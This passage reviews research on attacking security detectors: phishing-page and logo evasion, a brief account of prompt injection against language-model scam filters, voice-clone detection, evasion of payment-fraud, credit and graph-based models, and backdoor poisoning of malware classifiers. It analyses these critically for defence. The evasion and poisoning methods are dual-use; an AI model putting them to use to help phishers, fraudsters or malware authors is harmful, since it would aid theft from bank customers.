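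The hidden content alone reduced detection from 0.95 to 0. The abstract gives more prominence to attacks that combine a changed page with tampering inside the detector, which it says can cause the same fall. For the HTML-only detectors on δPhish, adding the tampering, which demands more of the attacker, left the results the same to two decimal places.

An extractor that ignored undisplayed content would probably defeat this trick, but it would have to work out what the browser displays before scoring each page. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan similarly think that checking whether every link on a page is real would take too long for a detector that has to classify the page before the user sees it.

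### Altered logos

These results are now partly history. Much recent research has moved from hand-written HTML features to detectors that compare what a page looks like with what a known brand looks like. Such a detector takes a screenshot, finds the logo and converts it into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar logos get similar lists. If e is the embedding of the page's logo and r that of a genuine logo on the detector's reference list, their similarity is

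cos(e, r) = (e · r) / (|e| |r|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. If the highest similarity on the list reaches a threshold θ, the detector concludes that the page claims to belong to that brand. It then checks the domain and flags the page if the brand doesn't own it.

Hidden HTML has no direct effect on a screenshot. In *It Doesn't Look Like Anything to Me*, Hao, Diwan and colleagues (2024) tested PhishIntention, a leading logo-based system, on pages that an earlier study had built to fool other detectors. Only 27 per cent got through, and some of those might have passed without any alteration.

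The new design checks a page's domain only after it recognises the logo, so an attacker can avoid the check by altering the logo until its similarity score falls just below the threshold θ. The operator could lower θ, but the detector would then mistake the logos of legitimate small firms for those of famous brands and flag their pages. A phisher who imitates a brand missing from the reference list can avoid the check without altering the logo.

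Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking logo-based phishing website detectors with adversarial perturbations*, trained a model to generate slightly altered logos and reported that up to 95 per cent of them evaded detection. People who compared the altered logos with the originals did not notice significant differences. Hao and colleagues object that the study tested only one component of a detector, without putting the logos on a phishing page and running the whole system, and that participants judged the logos in isolation. They also point out that the attack succeeded only 10 to 42 per cent of the time on average against detectors it was not designed for, and they consider some of the altered logos visibly stretched or cropped.

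Their own attack deliberately makes larger changes. They suspected that people overlook a big change to a logo if the brand's name, colours and general style stay the same. For logos made of text, they searched a large collection of fonts for ones that resemble the original but score below the threshold. For pictorial logos, they trained a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to keep the logo's style while moving its embedding away from that of the genuine logo. In one example, the Bank of America emblem keeps its red colour and diamond shape, but its stripes run in a different direction.

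Hao and colleagues covered 110 brands, 18 of them in detail. They first assumed an attacker with full knowledge of PhishIntention. For 11 of the 15 brands with text in their logos, they found more than 100 fonts that got a complete page past the system. For nine of the 11 brands with pictorial logos, they found more than 80 usable images each, and between 72 and 100 per cent of these still worked when placed on a page. They then tried the same logos, unadjusted, on Phishpedia, an older detector of the same type. For 17 of the 18 brands, at least 80 per cent got through. A phisher would therefore need only a detector similar to the one his target uses, and the genuine logos, which are public.

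Phishpedia and PhishIntention had seemed robust because their developers tested them against standard gradient attacks and stopped those attacks with gradient masking, which makes the model's gradient useless to an attacker. An attacker who searches through fonts needs only the similarity score, not the gradient. Hao and colleagues also examined retraining the detector on altered logos, including a version of the retraining designed to counter their own attack.

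*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) tested several visual similarity detectors on altered copies of 110 popular websites. Some changes were simple, such as writing Facebook's name in capitals in a different font. Both the simple and the optimised changes seriously weakened logo-based detection, so most phishers would not need a diffusion model to evade it. Removing the logo altogether left those detectors with no logo to compare.

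### Fooling the filter and the victim

A phishing page with no logo may pass the detector but convince nobody. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, point out that most research stops once a page has passed the detector, and they tested whether such pages deceive people, using 470 participants in the United States. They first built a random forest detector that caught 98 per cent of ordinary phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of legitimate ones. They then altered phishing pages in four ways and kept those that the detector missed.

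Each participant judged 15 screenshots, a mix of legitimate and phishing pages. Half of the participants saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw altered ones, including some that real phishers had made and that had got past a commercial detector. The table gives the percentage of phishing pages that participants recognised as phishing.

| Type of phishing page | Recognised by people |
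|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51 |
| New background image | 50 |
| Extra images at the foot of the page | 53 |
| Password visible as the user types it | 56 |
| Made by real phishers | 63 |
| Spelling mistakes added | 85 |

People recognized phishing pages by their spelling mistakes but mostly overlooked much larger visual changes. Of 89 coded comments on pages with a new background, only three came from people who correctly identified the page as phishing and mentioned the background. People also did slightly worse on brands whose websites they visited often, which Yuan, Hao and colleagues attribute to overconfidence.

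Multiplying the rate at which pages pass the detector by the rate at which they fool people gives an estimate of how much an alteration helps a phisher. Suppose a phisher puts up 100 unaltered pages, each of which would attract one visitor. This detector lets two through, and they fool about one person. If all 100 pages had a new background and passed, they would fool 50 people. With spelling mistakes instead, they would fool 15. These estimates are too high because they assume that every altered page passes, whereas the researchers discarded the ones that did not. But a page with spelling mistakes would have to pass only about 7 per cent of the time to do as well as an unaltered page. An alteration that people spot more easily can therefore still help a phisher if the filter blocks most unaltered pages.

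The same reasoning applies to the altered logos. In a test with 150 people, Hao and colleagues found that participants recognised 59 per cent of the pages with altered logos as phishing, compared with 45 per cent of ordinary phishing pages. The alterations made the pages somewhat less convincing, but the detector would have caught the ordinary pages.

The participants in the larger study knew they were looking for phishing, so distracted customers would probably do worse. But the participants saw only screenshots, without web addresses or anything to click, and some might have noticed a strange address if it had been shown. The figures are therefore better evidence of which changes people notice than of how many customers a real page would deceive.

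### Language-model filters and cloned voices

None of these experiments attacked an email filter built on a language model or a detector of cloned voices, and each poses a different problem for an attacker. An operator can give a language model an email and instruct it to decide whether the email is a scam. There is no fixed list of features to alter, but the attacker can reword the message, perhaps with another language model. The attacker can also put instructions to the filter in the email, which is called prompt injection. This can work because the model receives the operator's instructions and the attacker's text as one sequence of words.

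Rewording could be especially useful to a scammer because it can remove the mistakes that people use to recognise scams. When participants in the study by Yuan, Hao and colleagues explained why they thought a page was phishing, 38 per cent of their comments mentioned its text, more than any other feature, and many of these cited spelling or grammar. A fluent rewrite might therefore help a scam both evade the filter and deceive the victim. A fair test would compare the rewritten scam with the original on the same filter, then check that it still persuades people to pay. It would also have to measure how any defence affects honest mail. For example, a filter that blocked every email containing an instruction to disregard earlier text would also block a colleague who wrote "please ignore my last message".

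A voice-clone detector typically looks for traces that speech-generating software leaves in a recording, such as unnatural patterns in the energy at different frequencies. Some of these traces may be non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, meaning that they predict the label well but a small change removes them. A telephone line can remove them without any deliberate attack. Traditional telephone audio keeps roughly the frequencies between 300 and 3,400 hertz, so a detector that depends on higher frequencies loses that evidence during a call. Background noise can also cover fainter traces.

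Compression may also remove an attacker's optimised perturbation from the cloned voice, along with the traces he was trying to hide, so he has to design one that survives the telephone network. Pierazzi and colleagues require this robustness to preprocessing of a real attack. An experiment that feeds the altered file straight into the detector provides little evidence about telephone fraud. The experiment needs to compare clean clones, clones passed through a telephone codec, and clones perturbed before the codec, all from the same speakers. Without the second group, a researcher could attribute detector errors caused by the codec to the perturbation.

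The experiment also has to put genuine callers through the same codec, because a detector trained on clean recordings may also flag compressed human speech. Voice researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of genuine voices it wrongly flags. If a bank receives 10,000 calls and ten of them use cloned voices, a detector with an equal error rate of 5 per cent will catch nine or ten clones and wrongly flag about 500 customers. An operator would almost certainly raise the threshold to reduce the false alarms, and more clones would then get through even if no attacker had altered them.

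### What the researchers chose for the attacker

In every phishing experiment described here, the researchers chose the detector, the pages and the alterations, and they often knew more than a phisher would. The experiments are also less independent than their number suggests, since Giovanni Apruzzese co-wrote both *SpacePhish* papers, both attacks on logos and the user study with 470 participants. He and his co-authors have good arguments that phishers prefer methods that take little effort, but where an experiment assumes this, its results cannot confirm it. Lee and colleagues' 95 per cent figure does not show how many phishers, if any, alter logos in this way.

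## Laboratory attacks on payment-fraud and credit-risk models

Someone who pays with a stolen card, or applies for a loan with false figures, supplies only part of the record that the model scores, whereas a phisher can change nearly all of the page that a detector examines. The bank adds the rest of the record from its own files and from credit bureaus. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) adapted attacks from image recognition to tables of fraud data. Later experiments have examined how much damage an attacker can still do when limited to the changes a real fraudster could make.

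### How a payment record differs from a picture

Many sets of numbers do not describe a possible payment, whereas any set of pixel values makes an image. A payment amount has to be positive, and a card has one brand, which a model usually stores as a row of zeros with a single 1 (one-hot encoding). A gradient attack that ignores these rules may produce a card that is 0.9 Visa and 0.1 Mastercard, which a bank's software could reject before the model scored it. Nishad and colleagues write such rules in the general form g(x) ≤ b, where g is a list of functions of the record's features and b is a list of limits. They count an attack as a success only if the model misclassifies the altered record and the record obeys every rule.

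Fraud models also rely on totals and averages of a customer's past payments, which a thief can influence but not fully control because they also depend on payments the customer made. If a customer made ten transfers of €100 in the past month and a thief adds one of €2,500, the month's total rises from €1,000 to €3,500 and the average from €100 to €318.

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) points out that investigators see only the few payments that the system flags, so a fraudulent payment does not have to look normal to a person. In this respect, a fraudster has more freedom than an attacker working with images.

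Many fraud models have no useful gradient for an attacker to follow. A decision tree gives the same score until a feature crosses a threshold, and then the score jumps. Banks often use XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The lack of a useful gradient does not by itself make these models safe. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) notes that researchers have fooled tree ensembles too, and an attacker can always search by trial and error.

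### One attack under different rules

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much these restrictions matter by running the same attack on the same models under different rules. They used four public datasets:

- CCFD, real card payments, 0.17 per cent of them fraudulent
- IEEE-CIS, online payments, 3.5 per cent fraudulent
- Sparkov, simulated card payments, 0.6 per cent fraudulent
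- Lending Club, loans from an American online lender, 20 per cent of which ended in default

They trained a neural network, an XGBoost model and an ensemble that averages the two with a logistic regression. The main attack, a ten-step form of projected gradient descent, requires full knowledge of the neural network and can move each numerical feature by up to 0.1 standard deviations. If loan amounts had a standard deviation of $9,000, for example, the attacker could change an amount by up to $900.

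The first protocol lets the attack change any feature, even if the resulting record is impossible. The second runs the same attack and then filters out invalid records. The third repairs the record after every step of the attack so that it stays valid.

On the Lending Club data, the main repair concerns the monthly instalment, which follows from the other terms of the loan:

instalment = L × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1),

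where L is the amount, r the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1 per cent a month has an instalment of $332.14. If the attack raises the amount to $10,500 and lowers the instalment to $320, no such loan exists. The repair step, which Zeng and colleagues call projection, replaces the $320 with $348.75, and the attack continues from there. For one-hot categories, projection sets the largest number in the row to 1 and the others to 0.

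Zeng and colleagues also ran the third protocol with a mutability mask, a list m with a 1 for each feature the attacker can change and a 0 for each one he can't. If Δ is the change the attack wants to make at a given step, the full update is

x_new = R(Π(x + m ⊙ Δ)).

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature, so the mask cancels every change to a feature whose mask value is 0. A borrower's declared income and loan purpose get a 1, and his credit-bureau record gets a 0. Π keeps the record within the perturbation budget, and R is the repair.

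The table gives the results for the neural network. A "valid flip" is a record that obeys all the rules and whose prediction the attack changed. The counts are averages over three runs.

| | No attack | Unconstrained | Filtered afterwards | Projection | Projection and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, PR-AUC | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| IEEE-CIS, valid flips | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
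| Lending Club, PR-AUC | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Lending Club, valid flips | – | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov, PR-AUC | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| Sparkov, valid flips | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The unconstrained attack appears highly effective on all three datasets, but hardly any of the records it produced were possible. On the Lending Club data, filtering out the impossible records leaves about four valid ones that flip the model's decision, and a lender might wrongly conclude that the model is safe. The count is so low because the attack was not designed to produce valid records. When the same attack followed the instalment formula while generating records, it found more than 2,000.

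The PR-AUC after filtering is especially easy to misread. On IEEE-CIS, none of the altered records was valid, and the score is the same as with no attack. It seems to describe the original payments, and does not measure what a more careful attacker could do.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of unrealistic records instead of discarding them. Its tool counts a record fully up to a certain distance from the original and a tenth as much at twice that distance. Beyond that, the weight keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The tool treats only badly encoded categories as invalid, so it would not catch an impossible instalment. The case study is about network intrusion, so it doesn't show how the method would rank fraud models.

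### Why the mask helped one attack and stopped another

Taking features away from the attacker cut valid flips on the IEEE-CIS data from 93.7 to 4.3, as expected, but on the Lending Club data valid flips rose from 2,071 to 2,832.

The mask raised the number of valid flips on the Lending Club data because it stopped the attack from producing invalid ones. Dividing the valid flips by the share of all flips that Zeng and colleagues report as valid gives a total of about 2,829 without the mask and 2,832 with it. The total barely changed because the fields a borrower fills in himself were enough to change the prediction. Projection alone enforced only the instalment formula, so the attack could still break other rules, for example by giving a borrower more open accounts than accounts in total. The mask prevented this by freezing the credit records, and the share of valid flips rose from 73 to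 100 per cent.

On IEEE-CIS, the mask reduced the total from about 198 flips to 4, because the model relied mostly on features that the mask kept the attack from changing. With the mask, every remaining flip was again valid. An attack that could change every feature reduced PR-AUC from 0.433 to 0.075. Under the mask, the same attack reduced it only to 0.412.

A bank could therefore learn a lot by checking how much its model relies on what customers say about themselves. The answer also depends on what the mask's designers assume a fraudster can change. Zeng and colleagues call their IEEE-CIS mask conservative, and a fraudster with more control than they assumed over, say, his device or email address might do better than 4.3.

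Projecting the categories probably makes the attacker too weak in another way. With a budget of 0.1, the attack can lower the active number in a one-hot row from 1 to 0.9 and raise the others from 0 to 0.1. The original category still has the largest number, so projection always restores it, whereas a real card thief can shop at a different kind of merchant. The restored categories may explain why projection alone undid most of the damage on Sparkov, where the PR-AUC rose from 0.005 to 0.440.

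On the Lending Club data, the attack lowered the model's PR-AUC from 0.308 to 0.105. A fifth of the loans ended in default, so a random ranking would score 0.20, and one that placed every defaulter below every good borrower would score about 0.11. The attack therefore reversed the ranking almost completely, though the model was weak to begin with. Default also differs from fraud, since most people who stop repaying a loan have probably not deceived anyone. Zeng and colleagues count any changed prediction as a flip, so the 2,832 flips may include good borrowers whom the model came to reject. The figure does not measure how many bad loans an attacker could get approved, and the experiment does not estimate what such loans would cost.

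CCFD served as a control. Its publisher had anonymised the payments by mixing the original columns mathematically, so there were no rules to check, and filtering changed nothing. The unconstrained attack lowered the PR-AUC from 0.683 to 0.598, but the standard deviation was 0.19 before the attack and 0.26 after it, so the drop is weak evidence of an effect. Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that, which leaves about ten frauds in the CCFD test set. The results therefore depend on which frauds are selected, and three runs are too few to average out that variation.

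### Trees and defences

Zeng and colleagues attacked XGBoost with Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. On the Lending Club data, it flipped about 290 of XGBoost's predictions, compared with about 2,800 for the neural network. On IEEE-CIS, the unconstrained attack left XGBoost with the lowest PR-AUC of the three models (0.037), but after filtering, XGBoost had the highest (0.548).

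Neither figure shows how XGBoost would perform against a fraudster who keeps to the constraints, because Zeng and colleagues ran Square Attack only without constraints or with filtering afterwards. XGBoost, the model type that banks commonly use, was therefore not tested under the most realistic condition. Its apparent strength also depends on the attack, so its PR-AUC of 0.774 on CCFD under Square Attack is clearly not a measure of safety. HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions, brought the PR-AUC down to 0.002. The two attacks may not have made changes of similar size, however, because HopSkipJump looks for the nearest point at which the decision changes.

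The defence that worked best for the neural network was adversarial training. The table gives the PR-AUC under attack with projection and mask.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

On the Lending Club data, the adversarially trained model did as well under attack as the ordinary model did when not attacked. That is a large gain, though its score of 0.316 is still not far above the 0.20 of random ranking. Zeng and colleagues trained and tested with the same type of attack at the same budget, which favours the defence. An attacker who made larger changes or searched differently might succeed more often.

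Clipping, also called z-score validation, pulls any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. It failed because the attack moves a feature by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so an ordinary value stays far inside the limit. Clipping does change unusually large amounts, some of which are probably fraud that the model would otherwise have detected.

### Stealing from a bank's customers

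*FraudBench* measures changes to a model's inputs. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, by Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), instead started from transfers that a thief could actually make and measured how much money the thief could steal. Carminati, Polino and colleagues had already built a tool that hides fraud by imitating a customer's habits, and tested it on data from one of Italy's largest banks in *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (2018).

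The later study used about a million legitimate transfers from one banking group. The researchers had no labelled frauds, so they worked with bank staff to create synthetic ones based on phishing and on malware that takes over a customer's banking session. They trained five kinds of detector and added BankSealer, a system the bank was using. Each detector flagged the most suspicious 1 per cent of transfers, roughly as many as the bank's analysts could check.

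The attacker in the study has broken into customers' accounts and can send money to an account he controls. He chooses only the amount and time of each transfer. Before each one, he calculates how it would change the customer's totals and averages, then runs the result through his own substitute model. He sends the transfer only if that model classifies it as legitimate.

Carminati and colleagues gave the attacker four levels of knowledge. Even at the lowest, which they call black-box, he has a month of each victim's history and an older set of transfers from the same bank to train his substitute model. The table shows what this attacker achieved when he planned five transfers of €15,000 from each of 320 customers, €24 million in all. The first column comes from a separate test on the ordinary synthetic frauds.

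| Detector | Ordinary frauds caught (%) | Attack transfers missed (%) | Victims with a transfer caught (%) | Stolen (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96 | 62 | 68 | 8.1 |
| XGBoost | 94 | 87 | 26 | 13.4 |
| Neural network | 87 | 88 | 22 | 14.0 |
| Random forest with analyst feedback | 90 | 84 | 36 | 11.8 |
| Logistic regression | 46 | 98 | 5 | 16.2 |
| BankSealer | 12 | 75 | 26 | 11.7 |

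The attack clearly worked against the random forest, which went from missing 4 per cent of frauds to missing 62 per cent. BankSealer missed 88 per cent of ordinary frauds, partly because Carminati and colleagues kept the bank's own settings, but it missed a smaller share of the frauds in the attack. Its €11.7 million in losses therefore reflects poor tuning more than evasion.

The abstract gives the evasion rate as 60 to 100 per cent, but some results were lower. The rate was only 45 per cent against the random forest with analyst feedback when the attacker made smaller transfers and had the detector's own training data.

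Splitting a theft into many transfers gives the bank more chances to detect it. When the attacker made about 12 transfers of €2,500 per customer, the ordinary random forest missed 63 per cent of the transfers but caught at least one from 93 per cent of the victims. If each transfer had an independent 63 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that all 12 would do so was less than 1 per cent. Fewer, larger transfers worked better for the attacker. They also brought in more money, though partly because the attacker was trying to steal €24 million instead of €4 million.

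Knowing how the bank computed its features made little difference. Only complete knowledge of the detector mattered, and it let the attacker avoid detection entirely. Against the random forest, he then took slightly less, €7.7 million, because he held back every transfer it would have flagged.

Carminati and colleagues also tried standard gradient attacks. The simplest fooled a neural network 99.3 per cent of the time, but only 16.1 per cent of the records it altered also fooled a random forest. The attack changed the totals and averages directly, so the altered values might not have matched any real money transfer. Theory about how attacks carry over between models was more optimistic for the attacker, but it mostly concerned images and models similar to each other.

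Carminati and colleagues doubt that criminals would find the attack worthwhile. Banks guard their data, and the random forest would probably detect a thief. All the data also came from one bank, so the experiment doesn't show whether a substitute model trained on another bank's customers would work. If an attacker's transfers go undetected, the bank may later retrain its model on them as legitimate, which could help the attacker further. *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, by Paladini, Monti and colleagues, studies this form of poisoning.

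### Learning from refused cards

Lunghi and colleagues wanted an attack that needs neither a bank's data nor malware on each victim's device. They divide the features of a card payment into three groups: those the thief controls, such as the amount; those he knows but can't change, such as details of the card; and those he doesn't know, including the payment history of the card and of the shop's terminal.

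The attacker is a program that uses reinforcement learning. It proposes values for the features it controls, submits the payment and receives a reward of 1 if the detector accepts it or 0 if it doesn't. It then makes successful choices more likely. It has no access to the detector's weights or scores, but it receives an accept-or-reject result for every payment.

Each query is an attempted fraud, and the thief may lose the card if the payment is refused. Lunghi and colleagues therefore measure success as the share of all attempts that went through, including the early ones made while the attacking program was still learning. They compare this attack with mimicry, in which the thief has a sample of other people's payments and copies their general pattern. The table gives the percentage of successful frauds on simulated data, where the features keep their ordinary meaning.

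| Detector | What the attacker controls | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Everything | 15 | 37 | 75 | 86 |
| Random forest | Everything but card and terminal history | 24 | 25 | 28 | 26 |
| Neural network | Everything | 72 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Neural network | Everything but card and terminal history | 80 | 93 | 97 | 33 |

The results without the histories are the realistic ones, and they differ greatly between the two detectors. The neural network was nearly useless after a few hundred attempts. Against the random forest, the program learned almost nothing from 4,000 attempts. About 1,120 of those payments (28 per cent) would have gone through, compared with 18 per cent of unaltered frauds. The other 2,880 would have failed, possibly with the loss of as many stolen cards.

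Results on real card payments were better for the attacker. With half of the features unknown and a quarter known but fixed, he succeeded in 64 per cent of 4,000 attempts against a random forest and 96 per cent against a neural network. But that dataset is anonymised like CCFD, so Lunghi and colleagues had to choose at random which features the attacker controlled. This may have given him control that no real thief has, because an anonymised feature can be a mathematical mixture of the payment amount and the customer's past behaviour.

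Lunghi and colleagues also balanced their data, so that half of the payments were fraudulent. They say this doesn't directly affect their attack, but it does affect the detector. On the simulated data, the random forest caught 82 per cent of frauds with a precision of 95 per cent, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of honest payments. At a bank with 100 frauds among 100,000 payments, that would mean about 4,300 false alarms for 82 frauds caught. A threshold with few enough false alarms to be usable would let more fraud through, even without reinforcement learning.

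The study does not report how much money the frauds would have brought in. It also kept the detectors the same throughout, whereas a bank retrains its models. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) notes that researchers have developed most attacks against static systems, but fraud detectors work on a continuous stream of new data. If an attacker needs 4,000 tries, the bank may replace the model before he finishes.

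### Gangs and networks

A detector that scores each payment or claim separately can miss a group of people working together. Some fraud detectors therefore use a graph neural network, which represents accounts or claims as nodes joined by links such as a shared doctor. Each node's score depends partly on its neighbours.

A gang can exploit this by adding harmless-looking neighbours. Suppose a detector scores a claim by averaging the suspicion ratings of the claim and everything linked to it. A claim rated 0.9 with two neighbours also rated 0.9 scores 0.9. If the gang links it to six new claims rated 0.1, the score falls to 0.37, although the fraudulent claim has not changed. A graph neural network learns a more complicated combination, but the principle is similar.

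In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) trained a model to design such additions by choosing the features and links of all the new nodes at once. The attacker doesn't know the detector, but sees the whole graph and some of the fraud labels, and practises on a substitute model. They measured success as the share of the gang's fraudulent nodes that the detector classifies as legitimate. The table shows this share before and after the attack for three detectors designed for fraud.

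| Data | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news articles | 48 → 88 | 56 → 89 | 22 → 41 |
| Spam reviews | 30 → 56 | 59 → 94 | 28 → 30 |
| Medical insurance claims | 16 → 19 | 16 → 20 | 16 → 27 |

The attack did the most damage to detectors of fake news and spam reviews. It added between 2 and 12 percentage points on insurance claims, the only financial data in the study. None of the datasets contains payments, and Choi and colleagues do not estimate how much a gang would earn.

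They emphasise that large gangs are more dangerous. Among the fake news articles, CARE-GNN's error rate rose from 48 to 59 per cent for the smallest gangs and from 55 to 99 per cent for the largest. However, their measure of size counts a gang's neighbours as well as its members, and they let the attacker add more fake accounts to larger gangs, up to a limit, which may explain some of the difference.

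Choi and colleagues suggest that detectors should look at how the neighbourhood around a suspicious node divides into groups, and that adversarial training might help, but they tested neither idea. The attacker must also see the whole graph, which may protect insurers more than either defence, since a gang would normally know only its own part of an insurer's network of claims.

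## Laboratory experiments with backdoors and poisoned training data

The attacks on payment and credit models change the inputs to a detector that has already been trained. A thief with time to wait can instead change what the model learns the next time its operator retrains it.

Suppose the toy phishing detector also records which words a page contains. The thief puts up harmless pages with the same meaningless string in their footers. The operator collects them, correctly labels them "legitimate" and retrains the model. Every training page with the string is labeled legitimate, so training gives the string a negative weight, say −4. The thief then adds the string to his phishing page. Its logit falls from 2.0 to −2.0 and its probability from 0.88 to 0.12, so the detector accepts the page. Pages without the string score as before.

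Some harmless pages help the thief much more than others. In simple gradient training, each example changes the weight of every feature it contains by η(y − p), where y is 1 for phishing and 0 for legitimate, p is the model's current probability of phishing, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. A legitimate page containing the string therefore lowers the string's weight by ηp. Since p is 0.03 for a page with none of the three suspicious features and 0.38 for an honest start-up's page with a new domain and a login form, the start-up's page lowers the weight about thirteen times as far. If η is 0.1 and the other weights stay fixed, about 125 start-up pages bring the string's weight to −2, which puts the thief's page exactly at the threshold. Getting to −4 takes about 920, because p shrinks as the weight falls.

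### Outsourced training and worn accessories

In *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early experiment, the attacker controlled the training. The scenario was a customer who hires an outside company to train a model because training would take weeks on the customer's own machines. The researchers built a network for reading handwritten digits that matched the best networks on the customer's own test data but failed on inputs the attacker had chosen.

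*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) considers an attacker who controls only some of the training data for a face-recognition model. Banks already used face recognition to let customers into mobile apps. The attacker poisons the training pictures so that the model recognises anyone wearing a particular accessory as a chosen person. A fraudster wearing the accessory could then get into that person's account. He would first have to get his pictures into the training set, but companies often have their own staff collect and label the data.

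### Poisoning a malware detector without touching the labels

Antivirus firms usually train their own models, but they buy training files from platforms where anyone can submit a program and a pool of antivirus engines labels each one. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) exploit this open submission process. Their attacker submits harmless programs that contain a trigger, which the engines correctly label "benign", and later puts the same trigger into malware.

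The main experiments used EMBER, a public collection of Windows programs with 600,000 labelled training files and 2,351 features per file. Severi and colleagues tried two strategies for choosing the trigger, both using SHAP, a method that estimates how far each feature of a file moved the model's score towards "malware" or "benign". The first gives the most influential features values that are rare or weak evidence for either class, so that a few poisoned files can determine which class the model associates with those values. The second picks the feature value most typical of benign files, discards every file without it, and repeats the search among the remaining files. The resulting combination already occurs in hundreds or thousands of real programs, which makes it harder to spot.

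A model made of decision trees detected less than 3 per cent of malware carrying an eight-feature trigger when 6,000 files, or 1 per cent of its training set, were poisoned. The test used only malware that the clean model caught, so the detection rate before the attack was 100 per cent. Even with 1,500 poisoned files, the rate fell below half. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. The attack needed a larger trigger against a neural network. With 1 per cent of the training set poisoned, the network detected 5 per cent of the malware when the trigger had 32 features and 0.75 per cent when it had 128.

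These figures assume that the attacker can set any feature to any value found in benign files, which isn't possible with real Windows programs. Most EMBER features are hashes, which are very hard to set deliberately, and others depend on one another, so a general tool could change only 17 features. With 6,000 poisoned files and only those features, the tree model still detected 56 per cent of the triggered malware in one set of runs, compared with under 3 per cent before. Severi and colleagues report that doubling the number of poisoned files roughly made up the difference. When they ran the altered programs, every harmless one kept its benign label, but only 61 to 66 per cent of the altered malware still behaved maliciously.

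The weakest attacker tested had only the 17 features, a substitute model and a fifth of the training data, and used the harder-to-spot strategy. This attacker lowered detection by about 11 percentage points with 1 per cent poisoned data and by about 40 with 4 per cent. This attacker is probably the closest to a real criminal, and the results are much weaker than in the attack's best case.

Severi and colleagues also tested whether the operator could filter out the poisoned files before training. The best of the three filters was an isolation forest, which looks for files that can be separated from the rest with only a few random splits of the data. The table shows its results with 6,000 poisoned files and the 17 changeable features.

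| Model and trigger | Malware caught before filtering (%) | Poisoned files removed | Harmless files removed | Malware caught after filtering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, influential features | 56 | 6,000 | 11,480 | 99 |
| Decision trees, blended with benign files | 83 | 204 | 8,927 | 84 |
| Neural network, influential features | 41 | 6,000 | 14,512 | 100 |
| Neural network, blended with benign files | 85 | 175 | 13,289 | 80 |

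The filter removed every poisoned file with the conspicuous trigger but almost none with the blended trigger, which Severi and colleagues conclude is very hard to defend against. But the blended trigger was also much weaker, so an attacker limited to these features had to give up effectiveness to get past the filter. With real files, it got only 15 to 17 per cent of the malware past the detector.

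Limiting the filter to the 32 most important features also improved its results, but this assumes the operator knows the attacker will use important features. When the filter examined all the features, it found about 1 per cent of the poisoned files.

### A trigger for one author's malware

In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) designed a trigger that works only in combination with code that one malware author's programs already share. They restricted it this way because a trigger that makes any malware look harmless leaves a large trace in the model, and a malware author gains nothing by protecting competitors' programs.

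The attacker uses his own copy of a detector to search for a trigger that makes it classify his malware as benign, while still classifying other people's malware as malicious and benign apps as benign when they contain the trigger. He adjusts the trigger, retrains his copy on data poisoned with the new version, and repeats. He then releases benign apps containing the final trigger, without changing their labels.

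Yang and colleagues tested selective backdoors on about 150,000 Android apps, including 14,775 malicious ones from 400 families. They poisoned about 100 apps, or 0.1 per cent of the training set. For each of ten malware families, between 74 and 98 per cent of the malware carrying the trigger evaded detection. With the same triggers, between 9 and 66 per cent of other authors' malware also evaded detection, so some triggers were much more selective than others. On clean apps, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.923 and 0.928, compared with 0.926 for an unpoisoned model.

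The attack still worked when the attacker had only part of the training data. With a tenth of the data, success rates for three families were 95, 75 and 49 per cent, and with a fifth, the lowest of the three was 78 per cent. It also worked when the operator already had two-thirds of the family's samples, correctly labelled as malware. To build working apps, Yang and colleagues inserted intact pieces of code from benign software. They could produce only 2,171 of the 10,000 features this way, but between 79 and 93 per cent of the triggered malware still evaded detection. The success rate fell much less than it did for Severi and colleagues with Windows files, perhaps because Android apps gave the attacker far more features to use.

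The operator's strongest defence here was MNTD, which tests the trained model rather than its training data. The operator trains thousands of small models, half of them with random backdoors, and then trains another classifier to tell the two groups apart by their outputs on chosen inputs. MNTD had an AUC of 0.92 against the Windows attack by Severi and colleagues, but at most 0.57 against the selective trigger, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

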